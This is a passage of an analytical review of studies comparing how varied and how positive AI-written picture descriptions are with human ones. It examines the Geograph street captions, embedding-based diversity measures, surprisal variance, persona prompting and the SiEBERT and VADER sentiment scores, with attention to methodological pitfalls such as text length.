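Some encoders are unsuitable because they place all texts close together. In tests by Liu and Shu, DeBERTa, a language model that was not trained to compare sentences, gave random Reddit comments an average similarity of 0.924, which leaves very little room for differences in meaning to show. A common remedy is to subtract the average embedding of the whole collection and rescale the results to length 1, but this can give misleading results. Liu and Shu tried it on 293 short stories from an experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which writers who received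 an idea from an AI produced more similar stories than writers who received none. After the correction, the AI-assisted stories appeared more varied. They had been closer to the overall average, so subtracting it left short vectors, and rescaling these exaggerated small differences. The squared straight-line distance to each group's own centroid, without rescaling, still showed the original effect.

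The encoder also determines which kind of variety the score measures. In a case study, the *emb-diversity* paper compares 826 essays by people with 826 by language models. Both sets answer the same questions, with one essay per question in each set. The researchers embedded the essays with mpnet and then with an encoder trained to represent writing style separately from subject:

| Encoder | Measure | People | Models |
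|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning | Mean pairwise distance | 0.825 | 0.824 |
| Meaning | Vendi Score | 89.0 | 83.8 |
| Style | Mean pairwise distance | 0.348 | 0.089 |
| Style | Vendi Score | 3.3 | 1.57 |

The two sets are almost equally varied in meaning, but the human essays are far more varied in style. (The scores for meaning and style are on different scales, so only the comparisons within a row are informative.)

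The near-tie is evidence against the idea that model texts are always less varied in meaning than human ones. The evidence is narrow, though, because each essay in a set answers a different question, and both sets cover the same questions. Two essays on different questions will be far apart whoever wrote them. The near-tie therefore shows that the models' essays varied with the questions about as much as the human essays did. The result could be quite different if a hundred people answered the same question and a model answered it a hundred times.

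The street descriptions also cover many subjects, one per photograph, yet the same encoder showed a large gap in variety of meaning. This may be because a photograph leaves writers freer to choose what to write about than an essay question does. People can pick out the closed bakery or the view of the church, while the models had instructions to describe the most noticeable visible features.

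## Do models describe many different scenes more uniformly than people do?

The Geograph comparison tests this question directly, although it was part of a study about culture. Zhao and colleagues wanted to know whether a model's default view of a street is closer to the outlook of some world regions than others. They collected 3,000 street scenes from around the world and asked GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash to describe each one, first with no assigned identity and then as a person from each of seven regions. These scenes had no human descriptions, so the researchers also gave the models the 1,000 Geograph photographs to compare their descriptions with human ones.

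The neutral prompt was a request for a brief impression covering "the most salient visible features and the overall character of the place". The models also had standing instructions to write one English paragraph of 55 to 75 words, rely only on visible evidence, and not identify the exact location or speculate about "hidden social facts". The supplement gives these instructions for the worldwide scenes and no others for Geograph, so they presumably applied to both. The temperature was 0.

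The human texts scored 0.734 on distance to centroid and 0.686 on DISTINCT-2, two measures of variety. No model scored above 0.418 on the first or 0.392 on the second. The models' texts were also more positive.

All three companies have released newer models since then. Zhao and colleagues also tested three open-weight models (Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 3.2 11B Vision and Gemma 3 27B), but only to check the cultural results on the worldwide scenes. The comparison of variety with human texts uses only the original three models.

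### How much the descriptions depend on the picture

Another of the study's results shows that the models did not write much the same paragraph for every picture, despite the low distances to centroid. Zhao and colleagues measured the cosine distance between each model description and the human text for the same photograph. The averages imply a similarity of at least 0.46 for each model under the neutral prompt.

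The similarity between a model description and the human text for a different photograph is roughly the average over all pairs of model and human texts, which equals the dot product of the two sets' mean vectors. This can't exceed the product of the vectors' lengths, which are at most 0.609 for the models and 0.266 for people, so the average is at most 0.16. A model description is therefore about three times as similar to the human text for the same photograph as to the human text for a random one. It is even more similar to the human text for the same photograph than to the same model's descriptions of other photographs, for which the average similarity is 0.34 to 0.37.

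So the models' descriptions do depend on the picture. They are less varied because they also share a lot of material, whatever the picture shows. Some of this material might come from the models' own tendencies, and some from the prompt, which always asks for a comment on the character of the place.

### Asking for a British point of view

Zhao and colleagues also asked the models to describe the Geograph pictures as someone with a United Kingdom background would. For all three models, this reduced the cosine distance between the descriptions and the human texts by 0.005 to 0.016, to between 0.518 and 0.525.

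This is the best-controlled result in the Geograph comparison. Only the stated identity changed, while the models, pictures and human texts stayed the same, so differences between the human and model writing tasks can't explain it. But the effect is tiny. On the worldwide scenes, adding a regional identity moved a description an average of 0.134 to 0.180 from the neutral description of the same scene. If the UK prompt changed the Geograph descriptions by a similar amount, nearly all of that change was in directions that had little to do with what the contributors wrote.

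The researchers conclude that the UK prompt didn't restore human diversity. They quote dispersion figures only for the neutral prompt, so this is less firmly established than the change in distance. It is still plausible, because all 1,000 requests got the same added phrase. A British persona gives a model no new information about how one place differs from another, such as which corner shop used to be a bakery.

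The result is only weak evidence about the effect of stronger prompts. Telling a model where each photograph was taken, or asking it to mention only what a local person would find interesting, might increase variety much more.

### What Geograph contributors write about

The human writers did not have the same instructions as the models. In its *FAQ*, Geograph asks contributors for "a short description relating the image to the map square". Its tips page, *Writing Stellar Descriptions* (2008), suggests mentioning the weather and places visible in the distance. The page sets no length limit but calls 300 words a workable maximum. Elsewhere, Geograph explains that its idea of geography has grown to include social history, ecology and geology.

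Contributors may therefore write about what the models were instructed to leave out. *Understanding and Mapping Natural Beauty* (2016) quotes one caption: "Looking over the cairn down Trout Beck. Windermere and the sea in the ...". A model following the instructions could mention the cairn, the valley and the water, but would have to leave out the names Trout Beck and Windermere even if it recognized the places.

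Some evidence on how much these names matter comes from Nikiforova, Deoskar and colleagues (2020), in *Geo-Aware Image Caption Generation*. They collected 29,038 Geograph captions, which contained an average of 2.05 place names in about ten words. A contributor had captioned one picture "A path through Pitshanger Park, near Ealing in the west London suburbs". An ordinary captioning system of the time offered "a park bench sitting in the middle of a park". (The researchers chose captions with a spatial expression such as "near" or "north of", so place names are probably less common on Geograph as a whole.)

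Nikiforova and colleagues then trained two systems on these captions. One received only the picture. The other also received a list of up to 300 places and features within ten kilometres, with their sizes, types, distances and directions. The list came from OpenStreetMap, a free online map. The picture-only system learned to include place names but got them wrong. In one example, it placed a beach at Bembridge, on the Isle of Wight, in Roker. Adding the map data raised the score on CIDEr, a metric that gives extra weight to informative words shared with the human caption, from 7.38 to 70.53. The 100 captions that improved most all included place names that the contributor had also used.

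Both systems are far weaker than current models, and the study measured agreement with human captions rather than variety. Still, the nearly tenfold improvement from adding a map suggests that much of what makes Geograph captions differ isn't visible in the photographs. Repeating the experiment with a current model and measuring how varied its descriptions are would show how much of the gap comes from missing knowledge.

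Zhao and colleagues reduced this problem by keeping only human texts that described the visible scene specifically enough to compare with a model's description. This should have removed blank entries and purely historical notes, but the remaining texts could still contain a village name or a remark about a vanished railway. The filter may also have raised the human scores, because it favoured specific human texts over vague ones, while nobody discarded the models' vaguer descriptions.

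Another mismatch is that the instructions described the model as an observer of "urban street scenes". Geograph also covers farmland, beaches and mountain tops, and the study selected pictures by their text rather than by the kind of scene. If some of the 1,000 pictures are rural, the prompt may have led the models to use street vocabulary for them, making those descriptions more alike. The study also used a low setting for image detail, which can shrink a picture before a model receives it, so the models may have missed small details, such as the words on a shop sign, that a contributor standing in the street could have read.

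I don't think any of this fully explains such a large gap in meaning, but the study doesn't show how much of the gap would remain if people and models had the same information and instructions.

### How long are the human texts?

The difference in wording is less certain because DISTINCT-2 gives shorter texts higher scores, and Zhao and colleagues do not report how long the human-written texts were.

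A paragraph of 65 words, the middle of the models' range, contains 64 bigrams, so 1,000 such paragraphs contain about 64,000. Multiplying by the models' scores gives about 21,600 different bigrams for the least varied model and 25,100 for the most varied. At a score of 0.686, the human texts would need to average about 32 words to match the least varied model and about 38 to match the most varied. If they average fewer than 32 words, people used fewer different bigrams than any of the models, despite their higher score.

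A lower count would not show that the human texts are less varied, any more than the higher score shows the opposite, because the human set would also contain much less text. The useful question is what people would score if they had written as much as the models. The following table gives rough answers, using the same two illustrative growth rates as before (powers of 0.8 and 0.7):

| Average length of human texts | Different bigrams in 1,000 texts | DISTINCT-2 at 64,000 bigrams (power 0.8) | DISTINCT-2 at 64,000 bigrams (power 0.7) |
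|---|---|---|---|
| 10 words | 6,200 | 0.46 | 0.38 |
| 20 words | 13,000 | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| 33 words | 22,000 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 65 words | 43,900 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

In most of these cases people still score clearly higher than the models, which range from 0.337 to 0.392. The exception is ten-word captions with the lower power, where the human score of 0.38 falls within the models' range. Length would therefore have to be quite extreme to explain the whole gap by itself.

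Place names make the problem worse. A one-word name in the middle of a caption appears in two bigrams, and a two-word name in three, so two names can take up four of the nine bigrams in a ten-word caption. Most of these bigrams will be rare. *Describing place through user generated content* (Purves, Edwardes and Wood, 2011) classified the 1,000 most frequent terms on Geograph and found that only 38 were place names, compared with 237 on the photo-sharing site Flickr. If captions often name places but few names are common, many of the names must occur only a few times.

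Suppose that every human text has four bigrams containing a place name, and that none of these bigrams ever recurs. In ten-word captions, the other five bigrams would then have a DISTINCT-2 of 0.43, compared with 0.686 for all nine. Scaling this to the models' 64,000 bigrams, using the power of 0.8, would lower it to about 0.26, below the scores of all three models. In 33-word texts, the four bigrams matter much less, and the corrected score would be about 0.54, still well above the models' scores.

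These assumptions are deliberately harsh, since a bigram such as "in London" would recur. But they show that the result depends on a number that would take minutes to calculate. Nikiforova and colleagues collected captions that averaged 9.95 tokens (words and punctuation marks), but they included only captions of exactly one sentence. The filter for specific descriptions probably favoured longer texts. However, Geograph stores a title as well as a description, and if the study counted titles as human texts, the average length could be very low.

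The DISTINCT-2 result is evidence of compression only if the human texts are reasonably long, and nobody has counted the words yet. Even if the texts are long enough, the exact size of the gap means little.

### One model and many contributors

Geograph could also help separate differences between writers from differences between places, because its most active contributors have presumably each described thousands of places. Purves and colleagues examined 912,874 photographs from 2008 and found that 10% of contributors had supplied 90% of them. *CLIP the Landscape* (2025) reports that the site had 8.02 million photographs by May 2025.

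A researcher could take 1,000 descriptions by one such person and calculate their distance to centroid. If it were near 0.73, the variety would come mainly from the places and from what people choose to mention about them. If it were near 0.4, much of the apparent compression would come from comparing one describer with many. Repeating this for fifty contributors would show how much individuals differ and whether any are as uniform as a model.

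Zhao and colleagues had good reason to cap the number of texts from any one author instead, because a few enthusiasts could otherwise dominate the human set. Purves and colleagues mention an earlier attempt to map "Inner City" London from Flickr tags, which turned out to represent one person's view. The cap makes the Geograph texts a better sample of contributors in general, but more of the variety in the human texts can then come from differences between writers.

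Whether it is fairer to compare a model with a crowd or with individuals depends on the purpose. A planner who wants to know how residents see a town would otherwise consult many people, so one model should be compared with a crowd. Someone who wants to know whether models are worse than a person at noticing what makes each place different needs to compare them with individuals.

Geograph contributors aren't a sample of the public either. Purves and colleagues describe them as geography enthusiasts whose texts tend to emphasize physical features. They also suggest moderation may encourage a shared vocabulary and "agreed, rather than individualistic descriptions". If so, ordinary people describing the same places could be even more varied than the contributors. Unlike most of the other problems with the comparison, this one would make it understate the difference between models and people.

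### Descriptions of museum objects

*Polytropos* (2026) compares 1,870 descriptions by five models with 230 by curators, covering 374 objects from the Metropolitan Museum of Art and the Getty. The study generates an image from each description and compares it with the original photograph to test how much of the particular object the description preserves, rather than measuring how much the texts differ from each other.

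The reconstructed images usually showed the right type of object but not the specific one. They were recognized as belonging to the recorded culture 54.55% to 59.09% of the time, compared with 52.14% for the photographs, but only 0.49% were identified as the specific object. The descriptions apparently made objects look slightly more typical of their cultures than they really were.

The image generator may be partly responsible, since it could draw a typical vase even from a precise description. On the same objects, the models' descriptions lost the recorded culture about as often as the curators' did, but more often gained it when it had not been recognized from the photograph.

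A measure of variety between texts can miss this kind of loss. If a model used one standard description for Greek vases, another for Chinese bowls and another for Egyptian figurines, the three would be far apart in meaning. A collection with many types of object could then have a high distance to centroid, even though two different Greek vases would get nearly the same description. Testing for this requires groups of similar scenes, such as fifty terraced streets, rather than a collection as mixed as Geograph's.

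## Do people describe the same picture in more ways than models do?

People probably do describe the same picture in more ways than models do, but the evidence is indirect. Studies that show everyone the same picture isolate the differences between describers, which the Geograph comparison does not. The main studies measure how predictable captions are, how often a description repeats its own words, or how close a model comes to the typical human answer. None of them compares how much model descriptions of a picture differ from one another with how much human descriptions do.

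The variety in human descriptions is well documented. In *Describing Images Fast and Slow*, Takmaz, Pezzelle and Fernández (2024) analysed spoken descriptions of 307 everyday photographs, each described by about 15 Dutch speakers. For a picture of a crowded tourist pier, one speaker said only "a busy pier" (in translation), another described a busy street with restaurants, and a third began with the entrance to an aquarium. Across speakers, each photograph drew an average of 6.45 different first nouns. The number ranged from 1, where everyone started with the same noun, to 13, where almost everyone started with a different one.

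### Comparing captions by surprisal

Ilinykh and Dobnik took the five human captions of each of 5,000 MS COCO pictures and compared them with five model captions, one each from GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3. Their measure starts from surprisal, the negative logarithm of a word's probability given the words before it:

surprisal(*w*) = −log P(*w* | preceding words)

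With base-2 logarithms, a word with probability 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and one with probability 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. In a caption, "street" has a low surprisal after "city", while "bakery" has a high surprisal after "former".

The probabilities come from a separate language model, the scorer. The first scorer was a bigram model, which predicts each word from the one before it. For each picture, Ilinykh and Dobnik trained it on the human and model captions of the other 4,999 pictures. They averaged the surprisal of the words in each caption, then calculated the variance of the five human averages and of the five model averages. They repeated the test with GPT-2, a general language model from 2019, as the scorer.

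The models wrote one set of captions at temperature 0 (greedy decoding) and another with nucleus sampling, which draws each word at random from the likeliest candidates. The average variances were:

| Scorer | Model decoding | People | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bigram | Greedy | 5.20 | 2.17 |
| Bigram | Nucleus | 5.03 | 4.08 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | Greedy | 1.57 | 2.02 |
| GPT-2 (smallest version) | Nucleus | 1.57 | 2.91 |

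(The human figure differs between the bigram rows because the scorer's training text includes the models' captions.)

In the first row, the human variance is 2.4 times the models'. Caption length alone could explain this. The human captions averaged 10 words and the models' 39, and an average over many words varies less than an average over a few. If surprisal varied equally and independently from word to word, the variance of a caption's average would be inversely proportional to its length. The models' average lengths ranged from 16 words for InternVL3 to 77 for Llama 4 Scout, so the human variance would then be about 2.8 times the models' even if the two groups were equally varied. The real effect of length is probably smaller, because an unusual caption tends to be unusual throughout, but the study doesn't separate it from variety. Scoring only the first ten words of every caption would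 be a simple check.

Nucleus sampling removes most of the gap. It reduces the effect size (the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences) from 0.58 to 0.16. With a trigram scorer, which uses the two preceding words, the effect size falls from 0.56 to 0.08. The paper, however, describes the gap as narrowing only slightly.

Most of the increase in variance under random sampling seems to come from Qwen2.5-VL, so it doesn't show that sampling made the models describe pictures in more human ways. Under greedy decoding, the five models' average surprisals over all the pictures lay between 8.0 and 10.2. Under nucleus sampling, four of them lay between 8.5 and 9.1, while Qwen's rose to 12.1. These differences between the models' averages contribute roughly 0.7 to the greedy variance of 2.17 and roughly 2.2 to the nucleus variance of 4.08. Qwen sometimes produced emoji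 codes and Chinese characters, which the researchers removed, and its settings forced it to write at least 50 tokens per caption, so its higher surprisal may reflect odd text more than an unusual choice of what to describe.

With GPT-2 as the scorer, the models' captions vary more than the human ones. Ilinykh and Dobnik suggest that short, formulaic human captions are closer to the general English GPT-2 was trained on. Length may also affect the result, this time in the models' favour. GPT-2 uses everything earlier in a caption to predict the next word, so average surprisal tends to fall as a caption gets longer. Nearly all the human captions are about ten words long, while the models' captions differ widely in length, and this alone would spread out the models' averages. A few extreme cases must also dominate the nucleus figure of 2.91, because its standard deviation across pictures is about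 25. The greedy figure doesn't have this problem, and it too is higher than the human one.

Surprisal variance would be an incomplete measure of variety even if all the captions were equally long. Two people might caption a picture of a party as "a woman is cutting a cake" and "a dog is sitting under the table". The captions describe different things, but both use ordinary wording, so their surprisals could be almost equal and the variance close to 0.

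### Are five models like five people?

Ilinykh and Dobnik used five different models to imitate five people with different experience. This works only if the models differ in relevant ways.

Models have recognizable styles. In *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026) asked four models to describe 10,000 images and trained a classifier to identify which model wrote each caption. It was right 99.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. In a test with three of the models, it was still right more than 90% of the time after another model had paraphrased the captions, so the differences go beyond favourite phrases. For example, Gemini 1.5 Pro tended to mention the camera angle, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tended to mention the lighting.

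The five models therefore don't all describe pictures in the same way. But a classifier can tell them apart by small differences, as long as those differences are consistent. If one model's captions always mention the light and another's always mention the angle, they are easy to distinguish, even if both models' captions describe every terraced street as quiet and residential.

### Eighteen models and 2,043 people

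In *The Limits of Learning from Pictures and Text*, Rosenberg, Stadhard and colleagues (2026) used 40 photographs of ordinary places from their laboratory's collection. The photographs were unpublished, so they could not have been in the models' training data, unlike the MS COCO pictures, which may have been.

The study gave people and models 15 tasks. Some were factual, such as listing objects or describing the photograph well enough to "allow someone to identify the picture". Others involved saying where one might sit, what the place would smell like, how safe one would feel there, or what might change within five minutes. Of the 2,043 people who took part, ten answered each task for each photograph. Each of the 18 models gave 100 answers per photograph, task and prompt, at its default temperature. One of the three sets of prompts repeated the instructions given to people word for word.

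This design is good for measuring compression because it includes many answers to the same request from both people and models. However, the published measures of wording score each answer separately, so they only measure variety within each answer.

One measure of variety is lexical entropy, which applies Shannon entropy to the words of a text. A text of 16 different words has an entropy of 4 bits, and a 16-word text that repeats any word has less. Longer texts can reach higher values, so Rosenberg and colleagues adjusted for length with a regression. At the average length, the model texts scored 0.5 lower than the human ones. The gap narrowed as texts got longer but did not close at any length in the study. This is reasonable evidence that people repeated themselves less, although the adjustment had to correct for a large difference in length, with human answers averaging 14.4 words and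 model answers 56.3.

The other measure is the type-token ratio, which was 0.89 for people and 0.78 for models. The paper describes this as a difference at matched length, but its regression estimate of −0.11 is exactly the raw difference, so it doesn't appear to include an adjustment. An earlier version of the project gives a useful comparison. Stadhard, Rosenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Humans vs. AI*, a conference abstract covering 15 models, reported the same human figures but much shorter model texts:

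| Texts | Average length in words | Type-token ratio |
|---|---|---|
| People | 14.4 | 0.89 |
| Models, conference abstract | 28.3 | 0.84 |
| Models, full paper | 56.3 | 0.78 |

The length almost doubles at each step, and the type-token ratio falls by 0.05 and then by 0.06, as one would expect if length explained the whole difference. The two versions covered different numbers of models, so this isn't proof, but the ratio is only weak evidence that people are more varied.

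The researchers published their data online, so anyone could test between-text variety by having a model answer ten times for each photograph and comparing the distance to centroid of those answers with that of the ten human answers.

### Closeness to the typical human answer

The study's main measure, human-calibrated cosine distance (HCD), does use the meaning of the answers. It asks how far a model is from people, on a scale set by how far people are from each other:

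HCD = (*d* − *L*) / (*U* − *L*)

Here *d* is the median cosine distance between the model's embeddings and the human ones. The lower bound *L* is the typical distance between one person's answer and the centroid of the other people's answers about the same photograph. The upper bound *U* is the 95th percentile of the distances between an answer about one photograph and the centroid for another. If *L* is 0.3 and *U* is 0.8, a model with a *d* of 0.4 scores 0.2. A score of 0 means the model is as close to the human answers as another person would be, and a score of 1 means it is as far from them as an answer about a different photograph would be.

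With the human prompts, the models scored about 0.18 on general factual tasks. They scored about 0.17 higher on tasks about possible actions, such as where to sit or how to walk through the scene.

Some scores were negative, which means the model was closer to the human centre than people typically are. This happened in about 14% of cases for both factual and action tasks, 37% for sensory tasks, 41% for emotional tasks and 55% for predictions. Rosenberg and colleagues treat negative scores as a sign that the model's answers varied less than the human ones.

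Closeness and variety are only partly related, however. If all of a model's answers lie near one point, they must also lie near one another, so a strongly negative score may well indicate uniformity. But a model that gave the same unusual answer a hundred times would have no variety and could still score well above 0. Tasks about actions may therefore have a low share of negative scores because the answers were further from what people said, rather than because they were more varied.

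Prompts that the researchers had tuned to produce humanlike answers roughly tripled the odds of a negative score. This moved the models towards the typical human answer, which is not the same as making their answers vary as people's do.

The models did adapt their answers to the task. In embedding space, 80% of the answers' nearest neighbours belonged to the same task, for both models and people. With the tasks merged into their five broad groups, 91% of neighbours belonged to the same group for people and 82% for models, so the models' answers were more mixed across groups.

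### One caption near the centre

*VEGAS* compares people with a model on 332 short smart-glasses videos of everyday activities such as cooking. Each clip has five human captions and one by Gemini 3.1 Pro. On the study's scale, two human captions of the same clip were 1.53 apart on average. Gemini's caption was 1.07 from a human caption and 0.48 from the centre of the human captions.

The 1.53 is a distance between pairs of captions and the 0.48 is a distance to a centre, so they can't be compared directly. Five points about 1.53 from one another are roughly 1 from their centre. Gemini's caption was therefore about half as far from the centre as a typical human caption.

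This suggests that Gemini's captions were typical, but a single caption per clip can't show low variety. Four more Gemini captions of the same clip might have been similar to the first, or they might have varied as much as the human ones.

A central caption may also be a good one. For *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI*, Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026) collected 20 human descriptions of each of 200 images and had 50 other people vote for the best. They measured how similar the remaining descriptions were to the winner. Recent models scored about as well as the human descriptions that ranked just below the winner. Some of the variety in human descriptions comes from people who describe a picture badly, so a model that avoids their mistakes will look more central and less varied.

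*VEGAS*'s distance measure may exaggerate how central Gemini's captions are. For each clip, the researchers kept only the three directions in embedding space along which the human captions differed most. These directions capture 89% of the variation among the human captions, but they can miss differences between Gemini's caption and all of the human ones. If the five human captions were equally similar to one another, a caption about an unrelated subject would land exactly at their centre. Other results in the paper imply that Gemini's captions were related to the human ones, with a cosine similarity of about 0.63 to the human centre in the full embedding space. The paper gives no equivalent figure for individual people, so it is unclear whether Gemini's captions are more central than human ones in the full space.

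The clips and instructions also complicate the comparison. The researchers kept the quarter of clips in which Gemini's caption changed most when they showed the model only the area around the wearer's gaze. Such clips probably contain several things worth mentioning, which leaves more room for captions to differ. But the human annotators saw a red dot marking the wearer's gaze and were told to describe the action it emphasized, which should have made their captions more alike. Gemini wrote its caption without the dot, as a by-product of dividing the videos into clips.

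For another part of the study, the researchers collected up to six captions per clip from three models, at temperatures of 0 and 1. The caption closest to the human centre had an average similarity of 0.80 to it, compared with 0.71 for a caption chosen at random, so the model captions were not interchangeable. Comparing their spread with that of the human captions in the full embedding space would give much better evidence than the position of one caption does.

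### Where people look

People describe a picture differently partly because they look at different parts of it. *VEGAS* tested this on 300 presentation slides, using webcams to track each participant's gaze. The more two people's gaze differed, the less similar their captions were. The link was weak, with a correlation of −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in similarity. The task also encouraged this link, because participants had to describe what had held their attention.

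Kollenda, Reher and de Haas (2025), in *Individual gaze predicts individual scene descriptions*, found a stronger link with a more neutral task. They showed 100 scenes to 30 people for three seconds each and asked for a brief description of each. Differences in gaze between two people correlated with differences in their descriptions (0.33) and in their nouns (0.42), but not significantly with differences in their verbs or adjectives. Takmaz and colleagues compared photographs and found that those people looked at in more varied ways also received less similar descriptions, with a rank correlation of −0.485 between variation in gaze and similarity of wording.

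The differences between people were also stable from scene to scene. One participant in the study by Kollenda and colleagues mentioned text, such as shop signs, about seven times as often as another. The researchers used the pattern of nouns in descriptions of half the scenes to identify which of two people had described the other half, and they were right 97% of the time. Most participants were female German students, so a more mixed group might differ even more.

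The differences between people's descriptions are therefore more than random variation in wording. One person describing a picture repeatedly would probably give a narrower range of descriptions than 30 people would, because that person's habits would stay the same. A model has no equivalent of 30 different viewers, however many times it describes the picture.

Researchers sometimes assign models identities in the prompt to stand in for the missing viewers. In *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026) gave two small models, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma 4 E4B, 24 personas that combined gender, economic status, political orientation and personality. Each model described 50 urban pictures 50 times under every persona. It also rated how positive or negative each scene was and justified the rating.

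The captions hardly changed between personas. Captions of the same picture had an average cosine similarity of about 0.87 to 0.91, whether or not the personas matched. The largest effect of any attribute on this similarity was 0.021, for economic status in Gemma. The justifications changed more. For Qwen, they were 15% less similar between personas than within them, compared with 2% for the captions. For Gemma, they were 30% less similar, compared with 4% for the captions.

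The temperature was only 0.1, which makes near-identical captions likely whatever the prompt, and no people described the same pictures for comparison. Even so, the result differs in kind from that of Kollenda and colleagues, whose participants differed consistently in which things they mentioned. The personas mainly changed how the models justified their ratings of a scene.

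## Are model descriptions more positive in tone?

Models' descriptions scored as much more positive than people's in both of the main studies of picture descriptions. The size of the gap is hard to interpret, because sentiment scores depend on more than tone. One study used a classifier that has only two labels, positive and negative. The other used a word list that tends to give longer texts more extreme scores. Studies of text without pictures have produced mixed results.

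### A classifier without a neutral option

Zhao and colleagues scored the Geograph descriptions with SiEBERT, a language model fine-tuned to sort English texts into positive and negative. SiEBERT gives each text a probability for each label, and the sentiment score is the difference:

score = p(positive) − p(negative)

The two probabilities add up to 1, so a text with a 90% probability of being positive scores 0.8, and one with a 50% probability scores 0. The human descriptions averaged 0.387, or an average probability of 69%. The three models' descriptions averaged between 0.823 and 0.975, or 91% to 99%.

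Many descriptions of places are neither positive nor negative. "Junction of Mill Lane and Church Street, Ludlow" expresses no opinion, but SiEBERT still has to divide the probability between its two labels. Suppose that clearly positive texts score 1, clearly negative ones score −1 and neutral ones average 0. Very different sets of human texts would then give an average of 0.4:

| Human texts | Positive | Neutral | Negative | Average score |
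|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many complaints | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.4 |
| Some complaints | 50% | 40% | 10% | 0.4 |
| No complaints | 40% | 60% | 0% | 0.4 |

In the top row, people criticize almost a third of the places. In the bottom row, they criticize none and usually offer no opinion. Either pattern would be a real difference from the models' descriptions, but only the first would suggest that models praise places people dislike.

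Neutral texts may not average 0 either. SiEBERT was trained on 15 datasets of reviews, tweets and similar texts, according to its Hugging Face page. In a review, words such as "abandoned" and "broken" probably signal a complaint, so a description that only records an abandoned quarry might get a negative score. The page reports an average accuracy of 93.2%, which falls by about 3 percentage points on datasets left out of training. Those figures are for sorting texts into two classes, so they are weak evidence about neutral texts. Hartmann, Heitmann and colleagues (2023), who introduced SiEBERT in *More than a Feeling*, advise considering the number of classes and the length of the texts when estimating a classifier's likely accuracy.

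The SiEBERT page also recommends labelling part of one's own data by hand. Sorting 200 of the Geograph texts into positive, neutral and negative would show which row of the table is most accurate.

The different tasks could also widen the gap. A Geograph contributor can meet the site's requirements by naming a junction, whereas the models had to comment on the character of the place, which encourages judgements such as "tidy" or "neglected". Text length probably matters less because SiEBERT doesn't add up scores word by word, although a 65-word paragraph has more room than a short caption for a favourable closing phrase.

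These factors help explain why the human average is low, but not why the models' judgements were so consistently favourable. A model asked about the character of a place is free to call it bleak, but the most positive model almost never wrote a description that SiEBERT classed as negative. Its average score was 0.975 and no text can score above 1, so at most 25 in every 1,000 of its descriptions can score below 0. For the least positive model, the limit is 177. People given the same prompt might also be more positive than Geograph contributors, but nobody has tested this.

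### Tone in different parts of the world

The models' tone did vary with the picture. Zhao and colleagues also scored the neutral-prompt descriptions of their 3,000 worldwide street scenes and averaged the results over the three models. The following table shows five of the 20 regions:

| Region | Average score | Range across the three models |
|---|---|---|
| Australia and New Zealand | 0.968 | 0.951–0.997 |
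| Western Europe | 0.916 | 0.835–0.970 |
| Middle Africa | 0.915 | 0.776–0.992 |
| Western Africa | 0.798 | 0.580–0.911 |
| Caribbean | 0.772 | 0.508–0.970 |

Nine of the ten lowest-scoring regions were in the Global South, which the study defines as everywhere outside Europe, Northern America, Australia and New Zealand. Some Global South regions still scored near the top, with the Pacific islands in second place and Middle Africa almost level with Western Europe.

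Some of the variation between regions reflects the kinds of scene in each. Adjusting for visual type raised the average from 0.798 to 0.848 for Western Africa and from 0.772 to 0.803 for the Caribbean, but the overall pattern remained. The remaining differences could reflect the condition of the photographed streets or a bias in the models, and there are no human descriptions of these scenes to help tell which. The models also disagreed most about some of the lowest-scoring regions, and the Caribbean average is based on only 76 pictures.

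Models also tended to describe a region's streets more favourably when prompted to write as someone from that region. For each region, Zhao and colleagues compared the scores its scenes received under the matching identity with those under the other identities, then divided the difference by the standard deviation of the scores. The result was positive for 19 of the 21 combinations of model and region, but the effects were small, with averages across models ranging from −0.019 for Oceania to 0.160 for Northern Africa and Western Asia.

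On a subset of 270 Geograph pictures, the same index was negative for the human texts (−0.400 for England, −0.256 for Scotland and −0.062 for Wales) and higher for the models. The human figures are hard to interpret because each picture has only one human text, so no scene is described by both an insider and an outsider.

### Why longer texts get higher VADER scores

Rosenberg and colleagues measured tone with VADER, a program based on a list of about 7,500 words and symbols. Ten people rated each entry from −4 to 4. According to PyPI, a site that distributes the program, "good" is worth 1.9, "great" 3.1 and "horrible" −2.5. VADER adds up the values of the words in a text, with adjustments for negation and for intensifying words such as "very". The version in NLTK, the programming library that the study used, then rescales the total *x* to lie between −1 and 1:

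score = *x* / √(*x*² + 15)

VADER gives a text with no listed words a score of 0, so it doesn't share SiEBERT's problem with neutral texts. But its score grows with the length of the text. One word worth 1.9 gives a score of 0.44, two give 0.70 and four give 0.89. If a person writes one such word in a 15-word answer and a model writes four in a 60-word answer, both use positive words at the same rate, but the model's score is twice as high.

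On a scale from −100 to 100, the human answers averaged 9.67 and the models' answers 26.36. The models' answers were also 3.9 times as long on average. A rough calculation shows how much length alone could raise the score. Suppose people had written 3.9 times as much, with the same mix of positive and negative words and each word's value independent of the others. If most of their totals were close to 0, where the formula is nearly a straight line, their average score would be almost 3.9 times as high. If most of their answers already scored close to −100 or 100, the average would only about double, rising by a factor of the square root of 3.9. It would still rise because a slight positive lean is more likely to outweigh chance variation in a longer text.

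The models' average was 2.7 times the human one, which is within this range, so length alone could explain the entire gap. The models and people may still have differed in tone, but the published averages can't establish that. The researchers adjusted for length when they compared lexical entropy, but the sentiment analysis they report compares people with models without that adjustment. Dividing each total by the number of words before averaging would be a simple check.

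Differences in the writers' purposes are a less serious problem here than in the Geograph comparison, because people and models answered the same questions. However, people earned a fixed $0.25 per description, which gave them a reason to be brief. Some questions also contained positive words. When asked how aesthetically appealing a scene is, a person can answer "not very", while a model that replies in full sentences may repeat "appealing" and get a higher positivity score for it.

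Sentiment did not differ significantly between the tasks about possible actions, such as where to sit, and the other tasks. The positive tone may therefore not be limited to questions about feelings. However, only three tasks were about actions, so the comparison could easily have missed a difference.

### Tone in texts without pictures

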